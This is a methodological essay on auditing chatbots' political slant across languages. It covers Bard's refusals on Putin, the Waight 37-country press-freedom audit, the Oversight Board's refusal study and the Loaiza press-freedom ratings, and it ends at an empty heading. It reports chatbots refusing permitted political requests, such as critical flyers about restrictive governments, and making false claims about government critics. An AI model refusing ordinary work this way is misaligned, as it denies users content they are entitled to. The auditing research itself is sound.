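Some of the clearest political differences between languages have been in whether a chatbot answers at all. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Russian politics. They compared answers about Vladimir Putin's government with those about the Russian opposition and about American and Ukrainian politicians.

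Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Putin, even when the information was available through Google Search. Its refusals generally matched Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, which were revealed in leaks connected with the Russian search company Yandex. The match doesn't show that Google was following those guidelines, because blocking questions about sensitive politicians to avoid errors or trouble could produce a similar pattern.

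Urman and Makhortykh also counted false claims, which were more common in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A user who wrote in Russian could therefore get no answer about Putin but false claims about his critics. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, and Microsoft has replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, so these results describe older products. They still show that an audit that measures only tone can miss the effect of refusals, which contain no praise but can shield a government from criticism that users would have seen in another language.

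Auditors can measure refusals separately from the tone of the answers by asking each question in English and another language, then sorting the questions into four groups. The chatbot may answer in both languages, refuse in both, refuse only in English, or refuse only in the other language. Comparing the last two groups shows whether it refuses more often in one language. If it refuses 30 of 100 questions only in Russian and 5 only in English, the refusal rate is 25 percentage points higher in Russian.

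LLM judges can refuse too. When Waight and colleagues tested prompts from real users, they removed 37 observations because the judge refused. A missing verdict doesn't show whether the chatbot answered, so auditors should count judge refusals separately from chatbot refusals.

### How refusals change the score

In the original 37-country audit, refusals went to the judge like any other answer. For the 2026 rerun, the researchers dropped every question that the chatbot refused in either language. According to the *Cross-National Audit* page, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

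The effect of this choice is easy to calculate. If *r* is the fraction of questions with a refusal, then

share with refusals kept = (1 − *r*) × share among answered questions + *r* × share among refused questions

Suppose both models have a favorability share of 60% (an invented figure) on the questions they answered. The table shows what the share would be with the refusals included, depending on how the judge treats them.

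| Model and refusal rate | Judge always picks the English answer | Judge is evenly split | Judge always picks the target-language answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 33.6% | 39.8% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 2.5% | 58.5% | 59.8% | 61.0% |

The choice of how to count refusals hardly matters for GPT-5.5. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it can turn a moderate tilt toward the target language into a strong one, or even into a tilt toward English. These extremes are unlikely, but the real effect could still be large. If the chatbot refuses in both languages, the judge is comparing two similar refusals, and its pick is close to random. If the chatbot refuses only in the target language, the judge will probably pick the refusal as more favorable to the country when the English answer is critical, and the English answer when it is full of praise.

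Keeping refusals in the score means it reflects what users get, including refusals in place of criticism. But the score then combines how often a chatbot refuses with the tone of its answers, so a share near 50%, like Claude's on questions about leaders, could come from a chatbot that gives balanced answers or from one that refuses everything.

Dropping refusals gives a cleaner measure of tone, but only for the questions that remain. A chatbot may refuse the most sensitive questions, which are also the ones where its answers would have differed most. It may also refuse different questions for different countries, so the auditors no longer compare countries on the same list. Having fewer questions also reduces precision. Losing a third of 135 questions widens the margin of error for a country from about 8 percentage points to about 10.

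To drop refusals, auditors also have to find them. The researchers used a program that searches for typical refusal phrases in Chinese and English. It would miss a refusal in Thai or Turkish unless it searched the English translation. Some answers are hard to classify, such as one that opens by declining to take sides and then describes a leader's achievements at length. A keyword search could count that answer as a refusal, and the auditors would then drop an example of the slant they are looking for.

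## Correlating favorability with press freedom across countries

Once auditors have a favorability share for each of 37 countries, they can plot the countries on a chart, with press freedom along the bottom and favorability up the side. If the points slope downward, the chatbots' target-language answers are relatively more favorable where the press is less free. The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

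*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

*x* is a country's press freedom score, *y* is its favorability share, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all countries, and Σ is the sum over all countries. A value of −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means they show no upward or downward trend. Half of the data, the press freedom scores, doesn't come from chatbots, so the result is reliable only if those scores are.

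### How Reporters Without Borders scores press freedom

The French organization Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has published the World Press Freedom Index, which covers 180 countries and territories, since 2002. According to The Communication Initiative, each score draws on a count of abuses against journalists and media outlets and on a questionnaire, available in 23 languages, that journalists, researchers, academics and human rights defenders fill in.

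The questionnaire has 117 questions and sub-questions, according to Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023). They cover a country's political context, legal framework, economic context, sociocultural context and safety. Each of the five indicators gets a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their average. In RSF's published method (2022), all questions within an indicator also have equal weight. The political indicator has 33 questions, so one political question can move a country's overall score by at most 100 ÷ 5 ÷ 33, or about 0.6 points.

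An average can hide the reason for a low score. Suppose one country gets 80 on four indicators but 20 on safety, because criminal gangs attack journalists, and another gets 68 on all five. Both average 68, although the second country's government probably interferes more with what newspapers print. For an audit of state influence, the political and legal indicators matter most, but they make up only 40% of the score.

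RSF sorts the scores into five bands, and Waight and colleagues used the same bands to group their 37 countries.

| Band | Score | Countries in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85–100 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden |
| Satisfactory | 70–85 | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa |
| Problematic | 55–70 | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
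| Difficult | 40–55 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan |
| Very serious | 0–40 | India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan, Vietnam |

### Why the auditors averaged 2022 and 2023

Until 2021, RSF scored countries using seven categories. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *Reporters Without Borders Press Freedom Index* lists these categories, which include the transparency of institutions and the infrastructure for producing news. DW Akademie describes an older version of the index in which 0 was the best score and 100 the worst.

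For the 2022 edition, RSF developed a new method with seven experts from universities and the media. It also adopted a new definition of press freedom, which infoDOCKET's *Reporters Without Borders Releases 2022 Edition of World Press Freedom Index* (2022) quotes. The definition requires that journalists be able to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference, and without threats to their physical or mental safety.

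A country's score could therefore change between 2021 and 2022 even if nothing had changed for its journalists. To avoid mixing the two methods, Waight and colleagues used only scores from 2022 onward. They averaged the scores for 2022 and 2023 because the models they audited were trained on text up to 2023.

Averaging press freedom scores over two recent years reduces the effect of a single unusual year, but the average only roughly reflects the conditions under which the training text was published, because models learn from text published over decades. If a government tightened its control of the press only recently, much of the older text in the country's language comes from a freer period, and the country's current score makes that text seem more controlled than it was.

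Press freedom keeps changing, so an audit of newer models needs newer scores. ReliefWeb's *2026 RSF Index* (2026) reports that over half of the world's countries are now in the two lowest bands for the first time, and that the average score is the lowest on record.

### What critics object to

Newslaundry's article appeared after RSF ranked India below Afghanistan. The Indian government rejects the index as "non-transparent", and RSF has called that criticism an attempt to "destabilize" it. Conflits' *The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* argues that the index is useful as a warning but needs more local indicators to explain conditions in a country.

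If RSF were wrong about India alone, it would matter little, because one misplaced point out of 37 barely changes a strong correlation. An error that affects many countries in the same way would be worse. If the experts' view of Central Asia depended heavily on critical English-language reporting, and chatbots' English answers drew on the same reporting, Central Asian countries would have both low press freedom scores and harsh English answers. Their target-language answers would look favorable by comparison, even if state media had no effect on those answers.

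Auditors cannot rely on chatbots for press freedom scores. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom with a human benchmark and found that the models underestimated press freedom most in the countries where it is strongest. Five of the six also rated their home countries higher than their general tendency to underestimate would predict.

### Countries that have a language mostly to themselves

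People in both North and South Korea speak Korean, but one country has almost no press freedom and the other has a good deal. A chatbot's Korean answers may draw on text from both, so an auditor could not tell which country's media had influenced them. Waight and colleagues avoided such cases by requiring a minimum level of language exclusivity:

language exclusivity = 100 × speakers in the country ÷ speakers worldwide

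The researchers required at least 70% of a language's speakers to live in one country, using speaker numbers from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages. The language also had to be an official national language and one of 160 that a language-detection program had found in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. GPT-4o had to be able to translate it well enough, too. China just meets the threshold, with about 71% of the world's Chinese speakers, but the researchers had already audited it separately.

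The rule excludes English, Spanish, Arabic and French, because no single country has close to 70% of their speakers. As a result, the 37 countries include no Arab state and neither Russia nor Cuba. The audit does not show whether the pattern holds for some of the world's most tightly controlled media. A chatbot's answer to an Arabic question about Egypt's government could draw on Egyptian state newspapers, but also on Saudi and Qatari outlets with their own agendas. Any one government would probably have less effect on answers in a shared language like Arabic, though wealthy governments that publish across borders could influence answers about their neighbors.

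Waight and colleagues tested the importance of exclusivity in a separate audit of childhood vaccine schedules in 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should get a particular vaccine dose. The most common answer was the age in the U.S. schedule, which GPT-4o gave 68.8% of the time. They therefore looked at the 487 doses for which a country's official schedule differs from the U.S. one, and estimated that GPT-4o would give the country's own age 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% of the time if 98% did.

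This supports the idea that a country has more influence over answers in a language that few other countries use. The vaccine questions have a definite answer, so no judge had to assess tone. But even at 98% exclusivity, GPT-4o gave the local age only about one time in six. Exclusive languages may also differ from shared ones in other ways, such as how much medical text is available online.

### Afrikaans, Hindi and Urdu

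The exclusivity rule covers where a language's speakers live but not which languages a country's people speak. Most of the world's Afrikaans speakers live in South Africa, but only about one in ten South Africans grew up with the language. South Africa's press freedom score covers its whole press, much of which publishes in English. The audit compares that score with answers that draw on the Afrikaans part, whose writers may view the government differently from most South Africans. Repeating the questions in Zulu, which has more speakers and is also spoken mainly in South Africa, would show how much the choice of language matters, if GPT-4o translates Zulu well enough.

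Hindi raises a similar problem. Fewer than half of Indians grow up speaking it, and India has large newspapers and television channels in Tamil, Bengali and many other languages. English, the comparison language, is also a major language of Indian news. The audit may therefore partly compare one section of India's press with another, which would tend to hide an influence that affects both.

Urdu is the hardest case to defend. More people grow up speaking Urdu in India than in Pakistan, so it can meet the threshold only if the count includes people who speak it as a second language. Counting them is reasonable because many Pakistanis read Urdu newspapers but speak Punjabi or Pashto at home. But some of the Urdu text about Pakistan's government comes from Indian writers, who have little reason to repeat that government's messages.

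Exclusivity also depends on what counts as a separate language. Many linguists consider Tajik a variety of Persian. If Ethnologue grouped it with the Persian of Iran, Tajikistan would fall far below 70%. The same problem would arise for Serbian if it shared an entry with Croatian and Bosnian.

Each of these cases could add noise, but noise usually weakens a correlation, so none is a reason to reject the audit. Still, India, Pakistan and Tajikistan make up half of the least free band, so the results would be worth recalculating without them.

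### What the original audit found

For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet alike, the judges picked the target-language answer more often for countries with less press freedom. For the countries with the most press freedom, the Claude models' answers were about as favorable in the target language as in English, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favorable.

For the GPT models, part of the downward slope comes from free countries with unusually critical answers. Waight and colleagues link this to research showing that competition among news outlets can increase demand for negative news. Auditors should also report the average share in each band, because a correlation coefficient cannot show whether a slope comes from extra praise at one end or extra criticism at the other.

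The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, where the Claude models' shares stayed near 50%, so the number of leader questions affects a country's overall share. Suppose a country has a share of 70% on other questions and 50% on leader questions. With the usual 36 leader questions out of 135, its overall share is 64.7%. With 18 out of 117, as for Vietnam and Turkmenistan, it is 66.9%. The shorter lists for these two countries could raise their overall shares by about two points, which slightly exaggerates the correlation.

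When the researchers switched the comparison language to Spanish or Chinese, using a random 30% of the questions, the pattern held for every combination except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese was the more demanding test because Chinese state media also defend other authoritarian governments. Chinese answers about Turkmenistan may therefore already be favorable, which would narrow the gap.

The placebo questions generally did not produce the pattern, but answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favorable to China than answers in English.

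### Five other measures of media freedom

A referee for *Nature* pointed out that governments differ in their ability to regulate online content and suggested using data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates political institutions around the world. Waight and colleagues plotted each model's favorability shares against five V-Dem measures, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant more freedom.

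| V-Dem measure | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Content regulation | Whether the law lets the state remove any online content or protects political speech |
| Censorship in practice | How often the government blocks or filters political information online |
| Censorship capacity | Whether the government has the technical means to block websites, even if it does not use them |
| Freedom of expression | How far the government respects media freedom, political discussion, academic inquiry and cultural expression |
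| Indoctrination coherence | How far the media can deliver a single political doctrine |

The results were similar to the main ones for all four models, but the correlation was weaker for censorship capacity. The researchers had expected this, because the ability to censor differs from actual censorship. Haiti's government, for example, has little technical capacity to block websites, yet the country's media freedom is limited. A free country can also have the means to block websites and choose not to. If capacity had predicted the answers as well as actual censorship did, something else correlated with capacity, such as a country's level of technology, might have explained the results.

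The V-Dem results make it unlikely that the pattern depends on a quirk of RSF's questionnaire. But the five V-Dem measures overlap, and the researchers compared all of them with the same chatbot answers about the same 37 countries, so the results aren't five separate confirmations. V-Dem also relies largely on expert judgment, so its experts and RSF's could share some misconceptions.

### The 2026 rerun

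The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, according to Good Authority, and OpenAI and Anthropic had essentially retired the models in it by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the audit with nine newer models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3.

Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorability in these newer models, so a straight line accounts for 79% of the variation between countries. That is an unusually strong relationship for social science. The result is also stronger evidence than the original audit could provide that the pattern extends beyond outdated models and beyond two American companies.

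The correlation does not measure how much the answers change with press freedom. Favorability shares that fall from 52% to 48% along a nearly straight line can have the same correlation as shares that fall from 80% to 40%. To describe the size of the effect, auditors need the slope, which is how many percentage points the favorability share changes for every 10 points of press freedom.

It is also hard to tell whether the relationship has grown stronger since the original audit. The *Nature* paper presents its results as charts and gives no correlation coefficient, and the researchers changed several parts of the method for the rerun:

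| | Original audit | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4, from two companies | 9, from five companies |
| Judges | GPT-4o for GPT models, Claude Opus for Claude models | Six judges for seven models, one judge for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 |
| Refusals | Sent to the judge | Excluded |
| Countries | 37 | 37, plus China as a reference point |

Adding China probably strengthens the correlation a little, because it has one of the lowest press freedom scores in the world and every newer model still gives more favorable answers about it in Chinese than in English. China's point on the chart comes from a separate audit with its own list of questions. According to the *Model Audit* page, the researchers used Google Translate for the answers in that audit.

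Excluding refusals could push the correlation in the same direction. According to *Model Audit*, a refusal typically loses to a real answer in the other language. If a chatbot often refused to discuss Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen but answered in English, keeping the refusals would lower Turkmenistan's share and weaken the correlation. The researchers' code has an option to include refusals, so others can check how much they matter.

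Using more judges and more models can raise a correlation too, because averaging removes random error. If *V* is the variance of the true favorability shares between countries and *N* is the variance of the random error in each share, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*V* ÷ (*V* + *N*))

With 135 independent questions, the random error in a country's share has a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Suppose the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of −0.8 with press freedom. A single model would then show a correlation of about −0.73. Averaging nine models with unrelated errors would give −0.79, even though no model had become more biased. Messing's figure is for the newer models together, so it may show a stronger relationship than a typical newer model would alone.

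The same team carried out the rerun with much the same design, so it is also not an independent replication. *Cross-National Audit* lets readers compare individual answers, which helps them judge whether the differences are meaningful. But a study by another team with its own questions would be a better test.

### Why 37 countries count as 37 observations

An audit that asked a million questions each about Sweden and Turkmenistan, and covered no other countries, would measure both favorability shares almost perfectly but provide very little information about how favorability relates to press freedom. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation would be exactly −1 or 1 unless the shares were equal. The audit would need more countries to show whether there is a pattern, however many questions it asked about each one.

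The original audit asked 4,941 questions about its target countries, but it has only 37 press freedom scores. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that the correlation across 37 countries is −0.5. To find a 95% confidence interval, statisticians usually convert the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical:

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*))

standard error of *z* = 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

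Here ln is the natural logarithm and *n* is the number of countries. A correlation of −0.5 becomes a *z* of −0.549, and the standard error is 1 ÷ √34, or 0.171. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.885 to −0.213. Converting these limits back to correlations gives an interval from −0.71 to −0.21.

Within that range, press freedom could account for anywhere from about 4% to half of the variation between countries. If the auditors mistakenly entered 4,941 as *n*, the interval would shrink to between −0.52 and −0.48, making the estimate look much more precise than it is.

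The same method gives an interval from −0.94 to −0.80 for the rerun's correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries. If the countries are independent of one another, a correlation this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with the correct sample size.

### Clustered errors

Waight and colleagues mainly compared the average shares of the five bands. Sample size also matters for this comparison. The freest band has 810 questions but only six countries, and two answers about Sweden are probably more alike than one about Sweden and one about Estonia. If Swedish text is unusually critical of politicians, that affects the answers to many of the 135 questions about Sweden.

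Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating all questions about one country as a group. A simplified formula shows how much difference they can make:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

*m* is the number of questions per country, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a country. ρ is 0 when results within a country are no more similar than results from different countries, and 1 when they are identical. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 134 × 0.05, or 7.7, so the 810 questions contain about as much information as 105 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √7.7, or almost three.

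The differences between the bands remained when the researchers clustered the errors by country, so the audit's apparent precision did not come only from the large number of questions. However, the usual formulas for clustered errors tend to understate uncertainty unless the number of groups is fairly large. The "difficult" band has only four countries, so its margin of error is less reliable than the others.

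Auditors have to decide which observations to group together when they calculate standard errors. In the newer version of the China audit, several judges scored each pair of answers in two languages, and their scores for the same pair were likely to be similar. Clustering by question made the standard errors about 30% larger, which is equivalent to losing roughly 40% of the judgments (1 ÷ 1.3² ≈ 0.59).

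### Neighbors are not independent

Clustering by country still treats Norway and Sweden as unrelated, though they have similar languages, political systems and media. All six countries in the freest band are Nordic or Baltic. Four of the ten countries in the two least free bands are in Central Asia: Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. All four inherited their institutions from the Soviet Union, and Russian remains important in the region's media.

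What a model learns in one language can also affect its answers in related languages. When Waight and colleagues trained a small model on Chinese state-scripted news, its Japanese answers shifted too, probably because the two languages share many characters. Kazakh, Uzbek, Turkmen and Turkish are all Turkic languages, so the same might happen among them. The results for four of the ten least free countries would then not be fully independent.

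So 37 countries provide less information than 37 unrelated ones would. If they provided only as much as 20 independent countries, the interval for the invented correlation of −0.5 would widen to between −0.77 and −0.07. The same assumption about the 38 countries in the rerun would give an interval from −0.96 to −0.74 for the correlation of −0.89. Dependence between neighbors could therefore make a moderate correlation much less certain, but it would not eliminate the one in the rerun.

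A more serious problem is that region and press freedom are closely linked in this sample. Of the eleven countries in the two freest bands, ten are in Europe, and the other is South Africa. All ten countries in the two least free bands are wholly or partly in Asia. A downward slope could come from any difference between European and Asian languages, including how well the models handle them.

Auditors can check for this by calculating the correlation within each region. The sample has 19 European countries, ranging from Denmark in the freest band to Serbia and Hungary in the middle one. It has 15 Asian countries, from Japan to Turkmenistan, if Turkey, Georgia and Armenia are counted as Asian. If the slope appeared in both groups, a general difference between the two regions could not explain it. But this check has less statistical power. With 15 countries, a correlation weaker than about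 −0.51 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, even if all 15 were independent.

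## Asking about many countries in one language

Auditors can avoid translation by asking about every country in English, so that only the country changes. They can also include countries that share a language with others, such as Saudi Arabia, Chile and the United Kingdom, which the exclusivity rule keeps out of the 37-country audit. However, this design cannot show how the language of a question affects the answer. A chatbot that treats Thailand's king leniently in English might be more lenient or harsher in Thai.

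### Ten models and ten places

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

The Board wrote seven prompts. Two ask for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three ask for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority has done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two ask for an argument that justifies violence against the authority and a limerick that depicts or endorses such violence. Each prompt has four versions for each place, about a named person, an office, an institution or ruling party, and the government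 in general. Ten models each received every version five times, for a total of 14,000 requests. Some requests failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

The Board sent the requests in March 2026 from an internet address in Australia. It used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with their extra content filters switched off, so the results describe the underlying models rather than the chatbot apps built on them.

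The Board measured refusals as a result, rather than treating them as a complication in a favorability score. It also counted evasions, such as a flyer that praises its target. Language models sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
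| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

An auditor who asked only for opinions would have found no difference in refusals. For the flyers and limericks, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by fulfilled requests) were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide largely because there are only ten places, even though there were some 4,000 requests.

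### Which models refused, and for whom

The averages of 14% and 34% hide large differences between models.

| Model | Critical material refused, permissive places | Critical material refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
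| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The model names are the Board's shorthand, and "Claude Sonnet 4" is actually version 4.5. The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused more than most. The overall averages imply that their combined refusal rates were about 45% for permissive places and 65% for restrictive ones.

Three of the ten models treated the two groups almost identically. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro behaved very differently even though they come from the same company, so knowing a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its behavior. A model can also be even-handed on one task and not on another. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, but it refused 89% of the violence requests about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones.

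For three models, the Board reports how many of the five flyer requests about each named leader they refused:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| King Sihamoni, Cambodia | not reported | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
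| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five tries each, the difference between three refusals and five means little, but the difference between none and five is clear. Restrictive laws do not explain all the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdogan even though Turkey is in the restrictive group.

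Taiwan is an exception in the other direction. By the Board's figures, the ten models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 11% for the other four permissive places. The table seems to list several models under the wrong names, but this does not affect the averages. Taiwan's rate was higher than that of one restrictive place, though well below the 45% that *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports for China. The two Claude models had the largest gaps between Taiwan and the other permissive places. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about Taiwan's disputed status, which has nothing to do with its speech laws.

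### "Don't protest" is not praise

When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the authorities in permissive places than in restrictive ones. But they were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in restrictive places. The Board scored both answers as favorable to the authority in question, so the two effects ran in opposite directions, and an auditor who averaged the scores could have missed both.

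The models' reasoning helps explain the contradiction. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 such responses for permissive places. A model that advises against protesting in Riyadh may be warning about the danger rather than praising the Saudi government.

These results also depend heavily on the few models that rarely declined to give an opinion. DeepSeek-V3 was favorable to China's authorities in all 60 of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 was favorable to China in 84% of its answers and to Turkey in 2%, so its answers do not favor restrictive governments in general.

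### Grouping countries by law

The Oversight Board grouped places by law instead of plotting refusal rates against a press freedom score, the way Waight and colleagues plotted favorability. Grouping by law fits the Board's question better, because a press freedom score also counts things like the economic condition of the media, which have little to do with whether a user may mock a king. It also let the Board put monarchies in both groups, so a general reluctance to insult royalty can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer about King Charles and none about King Sihamoni.

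Laws alone do not separate countries well, however. Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, according to UNESCO figures that the Board cites. The Board therefore looked for evidence of enforcement, and used freedom-of-expression scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political freedom, as a rough check. Freedom House rates all five restrictive places "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so the two groups differ in much more than their insult laws. To isolate the effect of the laws, auditors would need to add some free countries that regularly prosecute people for insulting their rulers, and some unfree countries that do not.

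Comparing two groups also can't show whether refusals rise steadily as speech becomes less free or jump only for a handful of notorious governments. A continuous index that includes countries in the middle could distinguish these patterns. Scoring only the Board's ten places on such an index would not be enough, because a correlation calculated from the two extremes tends to look stronger than it would across all countries.

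Choosing extremes makes a difference easier to detect with few countries. There are 252 ways to pick five places out of ten, and only two would give the restrictive group refusal rates that rank as high as they did here, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Selection is a bigger concern, because the Board chose restrictive places that are prominent in debates about content moderation. Models may have learned from those debates that China and Thailand are sensitive subjects, and might answer differently about a less prominent government with similar laws.

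### Why the Board could not name a cause

Like other outside auditors, the Board saw only the models' outputs. A model that refuses to write a flyer about Thailand's king may have linked the king with legal trouble during pretraining, or learned in post-training to avoid anything that could endanger a user. Or its developer may have blocked the topic deliberately, perhaps under government pressure. The Board suspects that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences and that post-training explains the more consistent ones, but its data can't confirm this.

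The reasons models give for refusing are not reliable evidence of why they refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 once declined to make a flyer about Erdogan, citing a rule that applied to any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro often mentioned laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia. This shows that the model connects the requests with those laws, but not that Google told it to follow them. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor writes that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

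The companies could say more about the cause but have not done so publicly. Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

The Board emphasizes that its user was in Australia, where such flyers are legal. But a model accessed through a cloud service normally receives only the text of the request, and the flyer prompt begins by stating that there is a protest in the country concerned. That could reasonably suggest that the user is in Thailand, where a flyer insulting the king can lead to prison. Refusing would then be a clumsy way to protect the user. An Australian user would still not get the flyer, but the problem would need a different fix. Adding "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt would test this explanation. The limerick prompt provides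 a partial check because it mentions no protest. Most of the models that refused anything refused limericks less often than flyers, which fits this explanation.

### An index as a yardstick

Waight and colleagues used press freedom scores to predict how a chatbot's answers would differ between languages. Auditors can also treat such scores as the correct answers and measure how far a model departs from them. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues did this in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025), using the questionnaire behind the World Press Freedom Index. In early 2025, they asked six models its 117 questions about each of 180 countries. As in the index, the best answer to a question scored 100 and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced in between.

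The researchers subtracted the 2024 index score from the model's score and fitted a straight line to the differences:

model's score − index score = *a* + *b* × index score

If *b* is zero, the model is equally harsh or lenient everywhere. If *b* is negative, the model's scores become harsher relative to the index as press freedom rises. Moving the index score to the right-hand side gives a line for the model's own score, with a slope of 1 + *b*. The last two columns of the table show the scores this line implies for a country with very little press freedom and one with a great deal.

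| Model | Countries underrated | Slope (1 + *b*) | Implied score if the index is 20 | Implied score if the index is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.81 | 10 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 96% | 0.67 | 15 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93% | 0.64 | 17 | 62 |
| Falcon | 89% | 0.33 | 28 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | 87% | 0.68 | 20 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | 0.82 | 21 | 79 |

All six models underrated most countries, and all six slopes are below 1. GPT-4's line is 10 points too low for the unfree country and 23 points too low for the free one. The "paradox" of the title is that the models rate free countries more harshly. Loaiza and colleagues suggest this happens because journalists in free countries write a lot about their own media's failings, while censorship elsewhere keeps such criticism out of the training data.

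### How a flat slope can arise without politics

A slope below 1 can also come from the way a model uses a scale. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on most questions, but on a fraction *c* of them it doesn't know the answer and either picks the middle option or guesses at random. Both habits earn 50 points on average, so

model's score = (1 − *c*) × index score + *c* × 50

If *c* is 0.3, a country with an index score of 90 gets 78 and a country with a score of 20 gets 29. The slope is 0.7, close to those of Gemini, Qwen and Mistral, although this model includes no bias for or against democracies. The questionnaire may encourage such compression toward the middle. In the paper's sample question, on whether broadcast licensing is transparent, the middle option is "No opinion", worth 50 points.

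Compression alone would make the models overrate unfree countries, and they mostly did not, so something must also have lowered their scores for all countries. A compressed scale plus a constant downward shift can reproduce any of the six lines. For GPT-4, a *c* of 0.19 and a shift of about 16 points give exactly the line in the table. The slope therefore does not show that GPT-4 holds free countries to a stricter standard.

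Errors in the index would flatten the slope too. If the experts rate a country too generously, a model that rates it correctly will appear too harsh, and such countries are more common at the high end of the index. If errors make up 10% of the variation in the index, even a perfect model would have a slope of only 0.9. Auditors who use an index as a predictor can tolerate some random error, because it mostly weakens the correlation, but when they use the index as the standard for correct ratings, the same error makes the model look less accurate.

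Loaiza and colleagues do not discuss compression, and their robustness checks do not rule it out. They shuffled the order of the answers for 22 countries and still found slopes below 1. Shuffling tests whether the results depend on option order, but a model that picks at random would still average 50 points. The answer format also seems to matter, since Falcon's slope is 0.33 in the main results but 0.72 in a set the appendix labels open-ended. A real tendency to judge free countries harshly should not depend so much on the answer format.

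The researchers could test for compression by counting how often each model chose the middle option. They could also have the models rate countries on something less political, such as the reliability of the electricity supply, and compare the ratings with measured data. If the slope were just as flat, the cause would probably be how the models use scales.

### The home-country effect

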